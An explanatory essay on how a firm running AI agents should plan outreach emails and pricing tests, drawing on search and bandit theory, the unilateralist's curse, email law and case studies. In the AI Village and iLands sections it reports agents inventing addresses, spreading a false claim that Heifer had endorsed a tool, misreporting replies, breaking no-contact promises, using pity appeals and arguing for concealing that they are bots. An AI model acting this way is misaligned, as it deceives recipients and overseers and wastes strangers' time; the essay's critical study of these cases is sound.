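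Weitzman also considers a machine that digs gold from one mine after another and may break down for good after each. It should work through the mines in order of the amount of gold divided by the chance of a breakdown, highest first. The firm's email address is like this machine. Suppose writing to existing trade contacts would earn £50 with a 1% chance of getting the address blocked, while writing to a purchased list would earn £120 with a 4% chance. The ratios are 5,000 and 3,000, so the agent should write to the trade contacts first.

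The cost of opening a box should include the cost to other people. Suppose the firm needs one order worth £20, and each shop has a one in ten chance of placing it. An email costs the firm almost nothing, so each shop's reservation price is nearly £20. If the firm values a shopkeeper's two minutes at £1, the reservation price falls to £10. At £2 it falls to zero, and the firm has no reason to send even the first email.

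### Combining parallel and sequential tests

Weitzman's model leaves out parallel search. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, add it for a simpler problem, in which exactly one of *N* candidates is right and a test shows whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs *c*, and waiting for each round of results costs *w*. The best number of batches is the whole-number part of

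½ + √(¼ + 2*cN*/*w*),

but never more than *N*. The last batch can turn out to be empty.

If all candidates are equally likely, each batch should be smaller than the one before by *w*/*c* tests. Suppose exactly one of the 200 shops would stock the product, and waiting one round is as bad as sending 20 emails, so *w*/*c* is 20. The agent should then send batches of 80, 60, 40 and 20 emails, stopping as soon as it finds the shop.

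| Plan | Average emails sent | Average rounds | Total cost, measured in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 at once | 200 | 1 | 220 |
| Two batches of 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 180 |
| Batches of 80, 60, 40 and 20 | 130 | 2 | 170 |
| One at a time | 100.5 | 100.5 | 2,110.5 |

The best plan saves 50 units compared with sending everything at once, and a single pause halfway through saves 40. Sending emails one at a time would spare another 30 shopkeepers on average, but the firm would wait for about 100 rounds of replies.

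These figures depend on whose costs the firm includes. If it doubles the cost of an email to account for the reader's time, the first batch shrinks from 80 emails to about 58, and the average number sent falls to about 121.

Loch and colleagues describe how cheaper tests led drug companies to make and test hundreds or thousands of compounds per round instead of five or ten. AI agents have similarly cut the cost of writing an email to almost nothing, but shopkeepers don't reply any faster. A firm using these agents therefore has good reason to send larger batches if it counts only its own costs and waiting time. But unlike a rejected compound, each extra email takes up the time of someone outside the firm, because shopkeepers need as long to read it as before.

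Real tests also give wrong answers, such as when a shop declines because the email arrived on a busy day. Loch and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that such errors make parallel testing less attractive, but they had concluded the opposite in a 1999 draft. The firm should therefore rely more on their results about cost and delay than on this one.

### Learning only between batches

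The price test is a different kind of search because it does not end when one visitor buys. All 10,000 visitors will see some price, and the firm wants as few of them as possible to see a poor one. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. An agent chooses among several options *T* times and tries to keep its regret low. Regret here is how much worse the agent does than if it had always chosen the best option.

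In a *batched bandit*, the agent sees results only at the end of each batch. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyses a simple method for two options. The agent tries both equally often in the first batch. If one is clearly better, the agent uses it from then on. Otherwise it runs another, larger batch in the same way. Before the last batch, it commits to whichever option has the better average, because results from that batch would come too late to use.

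With *M* batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2¹⁻ᴹ). For 10,000 trials, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Batches | Power of *T* | Regret for 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| Feedback after every trial | 1/2 | 100 |

Looking at the results even once removes most of the loss, and a fourth batch brings the figure within 36 of the one for continuous feedback. These figures are growth rates, not forecasts of pounds lost, but they show why a firm with time for three or four rounds seldom needs to send everything at once.

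*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options. Having *K* options multiplies the regret by about √*K*, or 2.2 for the firm's five prices, but this applies to every row, so the comparison still holds. Gao, Han and colleagues also prove that adjusting batch sizes in response to results barely improves the rate, so the firm can fix its schedule in advance.

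Under the same simplification, the best three batches end after 193, 2,683 and 10,000 visitors. Equal batches do badly because the first would expose 3,333 visitors before anyone looked at the results, even if one price were obviously wrong. But a first batch of 193 would give each of the five prices only about 39 visitors. If 1.5% of visitors buy, that is less than one sale per price, too few to compare the prices. The firm should start with more than 193 visitors, but still make each batch larger than the last.

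Simulations support using only a few batches. Perchet and colleagues tested methods for choosing between two options with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. In one setting, with between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, their five-batch method had lower regret than a standard algorithm that used about 50 batches. The standard algorithm did better in most other settings, but with many more batches. With three options and 50,000 trials, Gao and colleagues found that an algorithm using four batches performed nearly as well as one with continuous feedback.

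More batches help when one option is clearly better, because the agent can then stop using the others early. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), a number of batches proportional to log *T* (about nine when *T* is 10,000) is enough to match the best rate in such cases. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) studies a method that chooses each option according to the probability that it is the best one, so the agent chooses poor options less often over time without having to rule them out.

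The theory leaves out any harm that doesn't reduce earnings. If visitors willingly pay a price that they later find unfair, the algorithm still counts that price as a success.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Pausing between batches is most valuable when the next step is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when its value might become clearer later. Preserving it now leaves both options open, while building on it does not. The OECD credits Arrow and Fisher, along with Henry (1974), with the idea of *quasi-option value*, the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

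Suppose the firm's 12 component orders cost £4,800 in total and it cannot cancel them. The product has a 60% chance of selling, in which case the firm makes £6,000 after paying for the parts. Otherwise the parts are worthless. Ordering now has an expected value of 0.6 × £6,000 − 0.4 × £4,800 = £1,680. If shops' replies will show within a week whether the product will sell, and a week's delay costs £500 in lost sales, the firm can wait and order only if it will sell. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × £5,500 = £3,300. The firm gains £1,620 by waiting, even though it is indifferent to risk and would expect a profit from ordering now.

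This only works if the information arrives while the firm waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits the component orders if the emails to shops have already gone out, but it doesn't fit the emails themselves, because an agent that sends none will know no more about shopkeepers' reactions next week than it does today.

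The case for delay is also less certain when a firm can commit partially, as *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument for delay holds more widely than economists generally recognize, though it identifies exceptions. A firm can often commit partially, by ordering two components instead of 12 or emailing 20 shops instead of 200. When it can get the information only by acting, a small first step like these is the closest option to waiting.

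### What a pilot can reveal

A *pilot* is a small first batch that the agent runs to find faults before a larger one. Suppose an agent plans to email 200 people, and the email has a 30% chance of containing a joke that offends everyone who reads it. If the agent sends all 200 at once, it offends either nobody or all 200 people, and the expected number is 60. If it first sends 20 and the replies reveal the fault, the expected number falls to six and the worst outcome is 20 offended people, but the agent has to wait for those replies before sending the rest.

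This example favours pilots because the fault affects every reader. If only a share *p* of readers object, and everyone who objects complains, a pilot of *n* emails receives no complaints with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 emails, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 14%, so a pilot with no complaints is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 14% of readers objecting. At that rate, the remaining 180 emails would offend about 25 people.

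A larger pilot gives a tighter limit, but it soon has to cover most of the firm's shops. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the agent would need 299 emails without a complaint, and the firm has only 200 shops. A small pilot is also likely to miss rare errors. If 0.5% of emails contain a harmful mistake, a pilot of 20 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

Many people who object never complain. If the email offends every reader but only one in ten complains, a pilot of 20 has a 12% chance of producing no complaints. The firm should allow enough time for replies to arrive and read them for signs of irritation. It should also choose the 20 shops at random, since its friendliest contacts are the least likely to object.

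Running several branches at once can make a pilot look larger than it is. Suppose the agent tests five versions of the email on four shops each. All 20 emails test anything the versions share, such as the product description, but only four test each version's opening line. If none of the four shops that receive a version complains about its opening line, the true complaint rate for that line could still be as high as 53%.

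### Dividing a risk budget

A pilot can't rule out rare but serious errors, so the firm also needs a *risk budget*, a limit on the chance or amount of harm that all branches together may cause. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of at least one serious error across 200 emails. If errors are independent, each email's chance of error, *p*, must satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ ≤ 0.05,

which means that *p* can be at most about 0.026%. A limit of 5% on each branch would be useless, because the chance of at least one error would then be almost 100%.

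The earlier error rate of 0.5% is about 20 times too high for the firm to send all 200 emails within its risk limit. At that rate, it could send only ten. If rehearsing on a copy catches nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.05% and the firm could send 102. To send the rest, it must make each email safer still or accept a larger risk.

The shares need not be equal. The firm might divide its 5% like this:

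| Activity | Share of the budget | Branches | Limit per branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry emails | 2% | 200 | 0.01% |
| Component orders | 2% | 12 | 0.17% |
| Prices | 1% | 5 | 0.2% |

Dividing the total allowed risk of error among the branches works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even when errors are correlated. For the same reason, a branch that creates helpers must divide its share among them, and some of the total must be left for later batches.

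But if all 200 emails copy one template and always fail together, the firm could stay within its budget while running a 5% risk of 200 serious errors. It therefore needs a second limit, on how many errors a single fault can cause. If the firm could honour at most 20 bad quotations, the agent should send no more than 20 based on the same price sheet before someone checks them. This is a reason for smaller batches even when the chance of any error is low.

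The firm can't confirm an error rate of 0.026% by counting errors, since it would need about 11,700 error-free emails. Limiting what a branch can do is easier. An email that quotes no price and promises no delivery date can't bind the firm to a bad price or an impossible date.

### When any branch can act for all

So far each branch has controlled its own small action, but sometimes one branch can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose five branches have access to a trade association's mailing list, which reaches every shop in the country. Each considers whether posting the enquiry there would do more good than harm. If four decide against it and one decides in favour, every shop still gets the email.

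Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents estimates it with an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, the chance that at least one agent acts is

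1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four independent agents, at least one acts wrongly about 50% of the time, and with 200, at least one almost certainly will. Even if the true value is −3, there is a 24% chance that at least one of the 200 agents will act.

The harm in this model comes from letting the most optimistic estimate decide, even though the agents are neither selfish nor biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

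One remedy is for each agent to require stronger evidence before acting when others could also act. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. With four agents and a true value of −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance of a wrong action from 50% to about 9%. The agents don't need to communicate, but they must know how many of them there are.

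The alternative is to make one decision for the whole group. For five agents with independent errors, the same model gives these results:

| Rule | Chance of taking a harmful action (*V* = −1) | Chance of taking a beneficial action (*V* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent may act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | About 0.01% | 42% |

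A majority vote does best overall. Requiring unanimous agreement prevents almost every harmful action, but it also blocks most beneficial ones because the most pessimistic agent decides.

The vote's advantage depends on agents making different mistakes, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. If five copies of a model always make the same error, all four rules give the same result as one agent deciding alone, which removes both the curse and the benefit of voting. Even models from different companies make strongly correlated errors, so five votes from copies of one model are weak evidence that an action is safe. A person who sees the evidence from all the branches is probably a better judge.

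Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote on whether to act may be fairer if it includes the people the action affects, not only those able to take it. When five branches vote on whether to email every shop, they are deciding how to use the shopkeepers' time. The firm can't poll every shopkeeper, but it can ask the shopkeepers' trade association whether its members welcome such enquiries.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. A firm can keep some of this benefit by letting any branch report its findings and argue for a change of plan, without letting it act alone.

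Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often handle the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong considers the curse most important for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. By the same reasoning, the firm's branches can propose as many emails as they like if a shared check decides which ones to send, but without that check the most optimistic branch could email the mailing list on its own judgment.

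### When delay does the harm

Caution has drawbacks too, sometimes for other people. Perchet and colleagues describe a medical study that measured patients' infections six months after treatment. The study would take a year and a half with their batch sizes. The standard algorithm might use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years, during which many patients outside the study could have benefited from the better treatment.

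In the model of Loch and colleagues, testing everything at once is best when a single round of waiting costs at least as much as all the tests together. In the firm's search for a willing shop, waiting costs far less than that. But suppose one component turns out to be a fire risk, and the firm knows only that one of its 200 shops stocks the faulty product. The agent should write to all 200 immediately. The emails take up 400 minutes of shopkeepers' time in total, which is little compared with the danger to a customer who buys the product while the agent waits for the first 80 replies.

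Even an urgent message needs some checking. A warning with the wrong serial number would mislead all 200 shops at once, and a second person could compare the number with the firm's records in a minute. The firm should also ask who would suffer from a delay. A customer at risk of a fire is a good reason to contact everyone at once. Missing a Friday sales target would hurt only the firm, which should weigh that loss against the time of the people it contacts.

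## Contacting people who did not ask to be contacted

The firm can weigh its sales target against the time of the people it contacts by putting a price on that time. If each of its 200 emails takes up two minutes of the recipient's time, the total is almost seven hours. At £15 an hour, that is about £100, which does not appear in the firm's accounts.

In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes receiving sales emails from AI agents. JayJay runs a small software business and mentioned it in an online forum in August 2026. Two agents found the comment, studied the business's website and sent emails that were relevant and mostly fair. The recipient of such an email could once assume that somebody had spent a few minutes on it, and the time required limited how many a sender could write. Agents remove that limit, so a firm that uses them has to set its own.

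### Outreach as a series of steps

The firm can treat the mailing as a task with seven steps:

1. Decide whether contact is needed. Some shops publish what they want from suppliers, and wholesale marketplaces list buyers who invite offers. The agent should use these first and then write to as few shops as will answer the question. If one shop in ten is interested and all reply, 50 emails estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points and 200 to within about 4. If 8 points is close enough, the other 150 emails waste five hours of shopkeepers' time.
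2. Verify every address and every claim. An address should come from the shop's own published details, never from a guess. A claim should come from the firm's records, not from another agent's message.
3. Say that an agent wrote the email, name the firm, and give a phone number or address where a person answers.
4. Remove duplicates across all branches. The agent should compare people and businesses as well as addresses, because a shop's "info" address and its owner's personal one may reach the same reader.
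5. Cap the number of messages per person, counting all branches together. One is a sensible cap unless the person replies.
6. Check a single *suppression list*, a list of people whom no branch may contact, at the moment of sending. The list should include everyone who has opted out, complained or said no. It should also outlast the project, so that next year's agent respects it.
7. Send a pilot, wait, and read the replies before sending more.

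Enforcing steps 4 to 6 in one place matters more than the order of the steps. A branch that checks the suppression list in the morning and sends in the afternoon will still contact anyone who opted out at noon.

### AI Village

AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gives a group of agents their own computers and email accounts, a shared chat and a goal. In October 2025 the goal was to reduce global poverty, and in November it was to create a popular puzzle game. The agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, then the game, and promoted both by email.

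Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the models had invented most of the addresses.

Two agents wrote separately to the charity Heifer International about the benefits tool, and two staff members each took the time to decline. One agent then falsely told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails to other charities, this grew into claims that Heifer had adopted the tool and was deploying it around the world. One of the agents making these claims had a note of the rejection in its memory.

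Verification failed here, for both addresses and claims. Heifer's two replies suggest that duplicates were not removed either. Most of the false claims never reached readers, but only because the addresses happened to be invented, and better models will invent fewer addresses. 300 delivered emails would have taken ten hours to read, at two minutes each.

A pilot might not have caught the problem. Tekofsky found that in the games campaign the emails generally started accurate and drifted from the facts after five or ten messages, although one agent made false claims from the start. If the agent rewrites the email each time, accurate emails in a pilot are weak evidence that the fiftieth will be accurate. After the pilot, the firm should therefore let the agent change only the shop's name and other details it has checked.

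The agents' reports were unreliable too. AI Digest, Sage's project for explaining AI, has a timeline on its website with summaries written by a Claude model and a warning that they may contain mistakes. According to the summary for the poverty goal, the charities sent no responses. A firm that wants to know who has refused should check the mailbox rather than ask the agent.

On Christmas Day 2025 the agents' new goal was to "do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers, and within half an hour it had written to Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the Village's public logs. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a change he had made to some software. It confirmed that the email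 had gone out by checking that the count in its "sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59.

Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry, both at being thanked by a machine and at the AI industry's wider effects. This time the address was right, the email identified its sender as an AI system, and the praise was broadly accurate, but the agent should not have contacted him at all. It checked thoroughly that it had sent the email, but its logged updates on the task contain no sign that it considered whether Pike would want one.

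Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied to Willison that the team had told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that it should probably have done so in the autumn, when the agents began writing to charities. By June 2026, agents also had to submit the recipient and text through a tool before contacting a real person, Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works*. Staff approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

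### iLands

The Village's staff could change the instructions for all their agents at once, but no single owner could do so on iLands. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) introduced the service in July as a network where agents work for people and for themselves. Users set up the agents, which look for paying customers and can spend what they earn on the computing they need to keep running. Antipov reported in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (2026) that the site showed more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September.

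Many iLands agents looked for customers by emailing strangers. Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies AI consciousness, told 404 Media that he had received roughly 40 emails from the agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologized to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration". Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (Smith, 2026) describes more than a dozen offers that the journalist Ernie Smith received in three days, mostly to do, for about $25, the kind of research he does himself.

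Tang's explanation is plausible because no one had to coordinate the emails. Thousands of agents with the same goal searched the same web for people who might care about AI agents, and many of them found Sebo. If each of the 40 emails came from a different agent, only about one agent in 1,750 wrote to him, and limiting each agent to one email per person would not have reduced the total.

The steps that failed were removing duplicates and capping messages per person across agents. The owners couldn't have fixed this, since none of them could see what the others' agents were sending. The platform didn't order the messages, but that doesn't settle who was responsible, because only the platform could count all the messages to one reader. Tang accepted this in practice by listing remedies on the platform's side. iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed can stop all iLands emails,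 and was reviewing rate limits, stop-contact controls and checks for several agents writing to the same person.

Recipients also could not rely on what agents told them. Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again without a reply and then repeated their offers. The firm's branches may make the same promise in good faith, as far as that applies to software, and break it after a crash or a change of session. So the suppression list has to block further emails regardless of what a branch has promised.

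### What the sender should disclose

Most of the iLands emails that recipients published said openly that an agent had written them. JayJay counts this in their favour but compares them to a recorded sales call, which is no more welcome when it is identified as a recording. JayJay also suggests naming the public source that led to the email, dropping false familiarity and urgency, and contacting only people whom the agent's owner would have contacted personally.

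An agent that needs money can be tempted to invent urgency. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an iLands agent called Yun that described looking for work as "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. An appeal like this takes more than two minutes of a reader's time if it leaves them worrying whether the sender can suffer.

A label also does not establish who is responsible. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, argues that an agent should disclose whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it. The Christmas email, for example, carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5" as well as the Village's, and Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The firm's emails should carry the firm's name, since the model's name is of little use to a shopkeeper.

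Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email from an agent that had tried for 20 hours to earn money online. The agent complained that websites block bots just the same whether or not they identify themselves, so every incentive favours concealment. This may well be true of automatic filters, but it is a weak reason for the firm to hide anything, since a shopkeeper who discovers the pretence has a better reason to complain than one who was told.

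### Two precedents from research

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites handle questions about privacy law. Their system automatically emailed sites under invented names to ask how they would process a request for personal data. Some emails cited the relevant law and asked for a reply within its deadline. A large company's lawyers would see such a question as routine, but to people who ran small websites, many of which those laws didn't cover, it looked like the start of a lawsuit. Some of them sought legal advice.

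Princeton's ethics board had concluded that the project was not research on human subjects because the questions concerned websites' practices, but people read the emails. After complaints in December 2021, the team apologized, stopped sending emails, told recipients they could ignore the messages and promised to delete the replies. The main failures were inadequate disclosure and the implication that recipients had a legal duty to answer. The researchers had some reason for the disguise, since site owners who know they are being studied may answer more carefully. This helped the study, but the burden fell on small site owners.

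In 2013, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman introduced ZMap, a program that could probe every public address in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, in under 45 minutes. With it they published guidelines asking researchers to explain the purpose of a scan on a web page at the scanning address, make it easy to opt out, honour opt-out requests promptly, scan no more than the research requires and spread the traffic over time. After about 200 scans, they had excluded roughly 0.1% of public addresses at the owners' request.

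These rules apply to email almost word for word, with one large exception. Offering an opt-out afterwards is fair for a probe, which takes a moment of a computer's time and usually goes unnoticed, but by the time someone can opt out of email, the first message has already taken two minutes of their time. The scanners' rules also have the same gap as iLands, because each research group keeps its own exclusion list and a network owner who wants no scans has to ask every group separately.

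### What the law requires

The law on unsolicited messages mostly depends on whether the sender is selling something.

| Law | What it covers | Main requirements | Does it cover an agent's thank-you email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act (US, 2003) | Email with a mainly commercial purpose, including email to businesses | Accurate sender and subject line, notice that it is advertising, a postal address, and an opt-out honoured within ten business days | No |
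| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (US, 1991) | Calls, including those with an artificial or recorded voice | Prior consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, except in emergencies | No, but it would cover the same message as a call to a mobile |
| ePrivacy Directive (EU, 2002) | Electronic messages for direct marketing | Prior consent from individuals, with an exception for existing customers; each country decides how to protect companies | No, unless it promotes something |
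| General Data Protection Regulation (EU, in force since 2018) | Use of personal data, including a named person's email address | A legal basis, notice of where the data came from, and an end to marketing when the person objects | Yes, if EU law applies to the sender |

American law lets a business email strangers without asking first. An offer of research for $20 is plainly commercial, so the CAN-SPAM Act applies to it, and a violation can cost more than $50,000 per email. The firm's enquiry is probably commercial too, since it describes a product and asks whether the shop would stock it. The Act allows ten business days to honour an opt-out, which suits a company that updates its mailing list by hand. An agent could send hundreds more messages in that time, so the firm should treat the legal deadline as far too long.

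An agent that gets no answer by email shouldn't start telephoning, because calls are riskier. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts no longer have to follow the Commission's interpretation, but it would be rash to rely on them rejecting it. Damages start at $500 per call, so 200 unlawful calls would cost at least $100,000.

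European rules are stricter, and the 2002 directive still applies because the European Commission abandoned its planned replacement in 2025. Germany generally requires consent even for marketing emails to businesses. Britain kept its own version of the rules after leaving the EU. If the firm and its shops are there, the firm may email limited companies without consent but not most sole traders, so the agent has to find out each shop's legal form before writing. The duty to tell people where their data came from matches JayJay's advice to name the source.

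Marketing rules mostly don't cover non-commercial email sent by AI agents. The CAN-SPAM Act sets harsher penalties for senders of unlawful commercial email who automatically generate addresses by combining names and letters, but it wouldn't apply to a charity's agents promoting a free tool. It also doesn't cover the thank-you note sent to Pike or the iLands emails that asked Sebo about AI consciousness. These messages took as much of the reader's time as a sales pitch, so an agent's operator can't decide whether to send them just by checking that they're legal.

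### Limits set by mail providers

Mail providers judge senders by complaints, regardless of motive. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Those who send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail must also meet other conditions, including one-click unsubscribing from marketing messages. The limit remains current, and *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* (Touil, 2026) describes a new service that warns senders when they reach it. Yahoo and Microsoft have their own rules for bulk senders. Since November 2025, Gmail has increasingly rejected mail that breaks its rules, according to the marketing blog *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026).

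The firm's earlier complaint limit of 0.30% matches Gmail's, and one complaint about its 200 emails would exceed it. Google's reporting service may also show no figures for a sender this small, in which case the firm would first notice a problem when its emails failed to arrive.

A limit on the complaint rate for a shared domain gives each agent little reason for restraint. The iLands emails that Smith received all came from one domain. If 70,000 agents each sent one email a day through it, one more complaint would raise the rate by about 0.0014 percentage points, which no single agent would notice. But if the rate passed 0.3%, every agent's mail would suffer.

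Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* set a higher standard. Spamhaus publishes lists of suspect senders that many mail systems use to filter email. It defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, as Kgomo notes, so a useful or kind message can still be spam. To stay off its lists, senders must get each subscriber to confirm their address before mailing them. The guidelines warn that purchased and harvested lists often contain *spam traps*, addresses that exist to catch careless senders. None of the firm's 200 shops has signed up, so the mailing could put the firm on a blocklist even where the law allows it.

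Since November 2026, Spamhaus has also been phasing in a requirement that a mail server's IP address and name point to each other. Schneier's correspondent had set up its own mail server without meeting this requirement, and it reported that six of seven receiving systems accepted its emails. The requirement should make such emails harder to deliver, which matters because an agent barred from the firm's email account might send from its own server instead.

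### Whether a person should approve each message

Willison objected to the Village's agents writing to strangers without human review, though he thought it inevitable that they would make mistakes. He believed a person should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He repeated the argument in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), about an agent-run café that bothered suppliers and the police, and called for operators to stay involved in outward actions that affect other people.

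The experimenters let the agents act because they wanted to learn how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event, which require contact with the outside world. Frequent intervention would also have made it hard to tell what the agents could do alone. Binksmith thought the emails wasted very little time. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes his view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

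These are good reasons to let agents write emails, but weaker reasons to send them. If experimenters hold the agent's drafts in a queue, they still learn whom it would contact and what it would claim, and miss only the recipients' reactions. The Village's staff did learn from those reactions, which Binksmith admitted were more negative than the team had predicted. But they could have learned much the same thing by showing the drafts to volunteers.

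The time approval takes is a more serious objection. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it has grown to 27 agents working eight hours. If each agent proposed two emails an hour, a reviewer who spent a minute on each email would need more than seven hours a day, and would soon tire and approve everything.

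At the same pace, the firm's owner would need a little over three hours. It is reasonable to expect a sender to spend one minute on a message that will take a stranger two. The owner could cut the total to a little over an hour by spending ten minutes on the wording, ten seconds on each shop's name and address, and a minute on each of the 20 pilot emails. A program would then block any email that departed from the approved text. This works only if the emails are nearly identical, so an agent that writes something different to every shop still needs the full review.

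Approval alone wouldn't have spared Sebo, because 40 owners could each have approved one reasonable-looking email. Approval also protects recipients only if the reviewer considers their interests, and people have long approved spam. The Village's test of substantial value to the recipient is therefore as important as approval. If 200 shops each spend two minutes reading an email and one in ten wants the firm's product, the 20 interested shops must each gain the equivalent of 20 minutes to make up for the 400 minutes spent reading. If the agent screens the shops first and raises the share to one in four, it can reach 20 interested shops with 80 emails and save the other 120 shops four hours of reading.

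The Village doesn't require approval for replies to people who wrote to an agent first. The firm could make a similar exception for simple questions, so that a shopkeeper who asks what sizes the product comes in doesn't have to wait for the owner to approve the answer.

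## Running experiments on users

A shopkeeper who gets an unwanted email can complain about it, but a visitor to the firm's website who sees a price of £30 has no way of knowing that the next visitor will see £24. If the firm showed its five prices to 10,000 people and received no objections, that would be poor evidence that nobody minds.

### From A/B tests to software that invents the versions

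In an *A/B test*, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two or more versions of something and compares the results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the version. *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* (Thomke, 2020) reports that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run more than 10,000 online experiments a year.

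Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* explains how a bandit test, like the batched ones described earlier, instead moves people toward the better-performing versions as results come in. This spares later visitors a poor price, but the firm learns less about that price, and the earliest visitors bear most of the harm.

In both kinds of test, a person usually writes the versions, but software can now write them too. An agent told to find out what sells might rewrite the product description, add a countdown clock and lower the price for one visitor, then try a different combination on the next. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) call this autonomous experimentation and judge it by three principles from research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They warn that some of the common ways of reducing harm are hard to apply to it.

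Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, usually by asking for consent, but nobody can describe a version to users before the software generates it. Beneficence means keeping risks low. A reviewer can check five prices in a minute, but if the software keeps generating new pages, the reviewer would have to keep checking until the test ended. Justice means sharing the risk fairly, but software that adapts to each visitor may experiment more on some groups than on others, even if nobody decided that it should.

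The firm can solve much of this by setting limits instead of approving each version. It might allow any price between £18 and £30, and forbid countdown clocks and false claims about stock. A reviewer can then judge the worst page the agent could produce without seeing every page.

### Two tests on social networks

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the test in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For some users, each friend's post that contained a positive word had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing. For others, Facebook hid posts that contained a negative word in the same way. For two control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

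When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed them fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Word counts are a rough measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word.

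These effects are very small, but that does not show the test was harmless. Kramer and his colleagues pointed out that even a tiny effect, across all of Facebook, would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed, and the researchers did not look for one.

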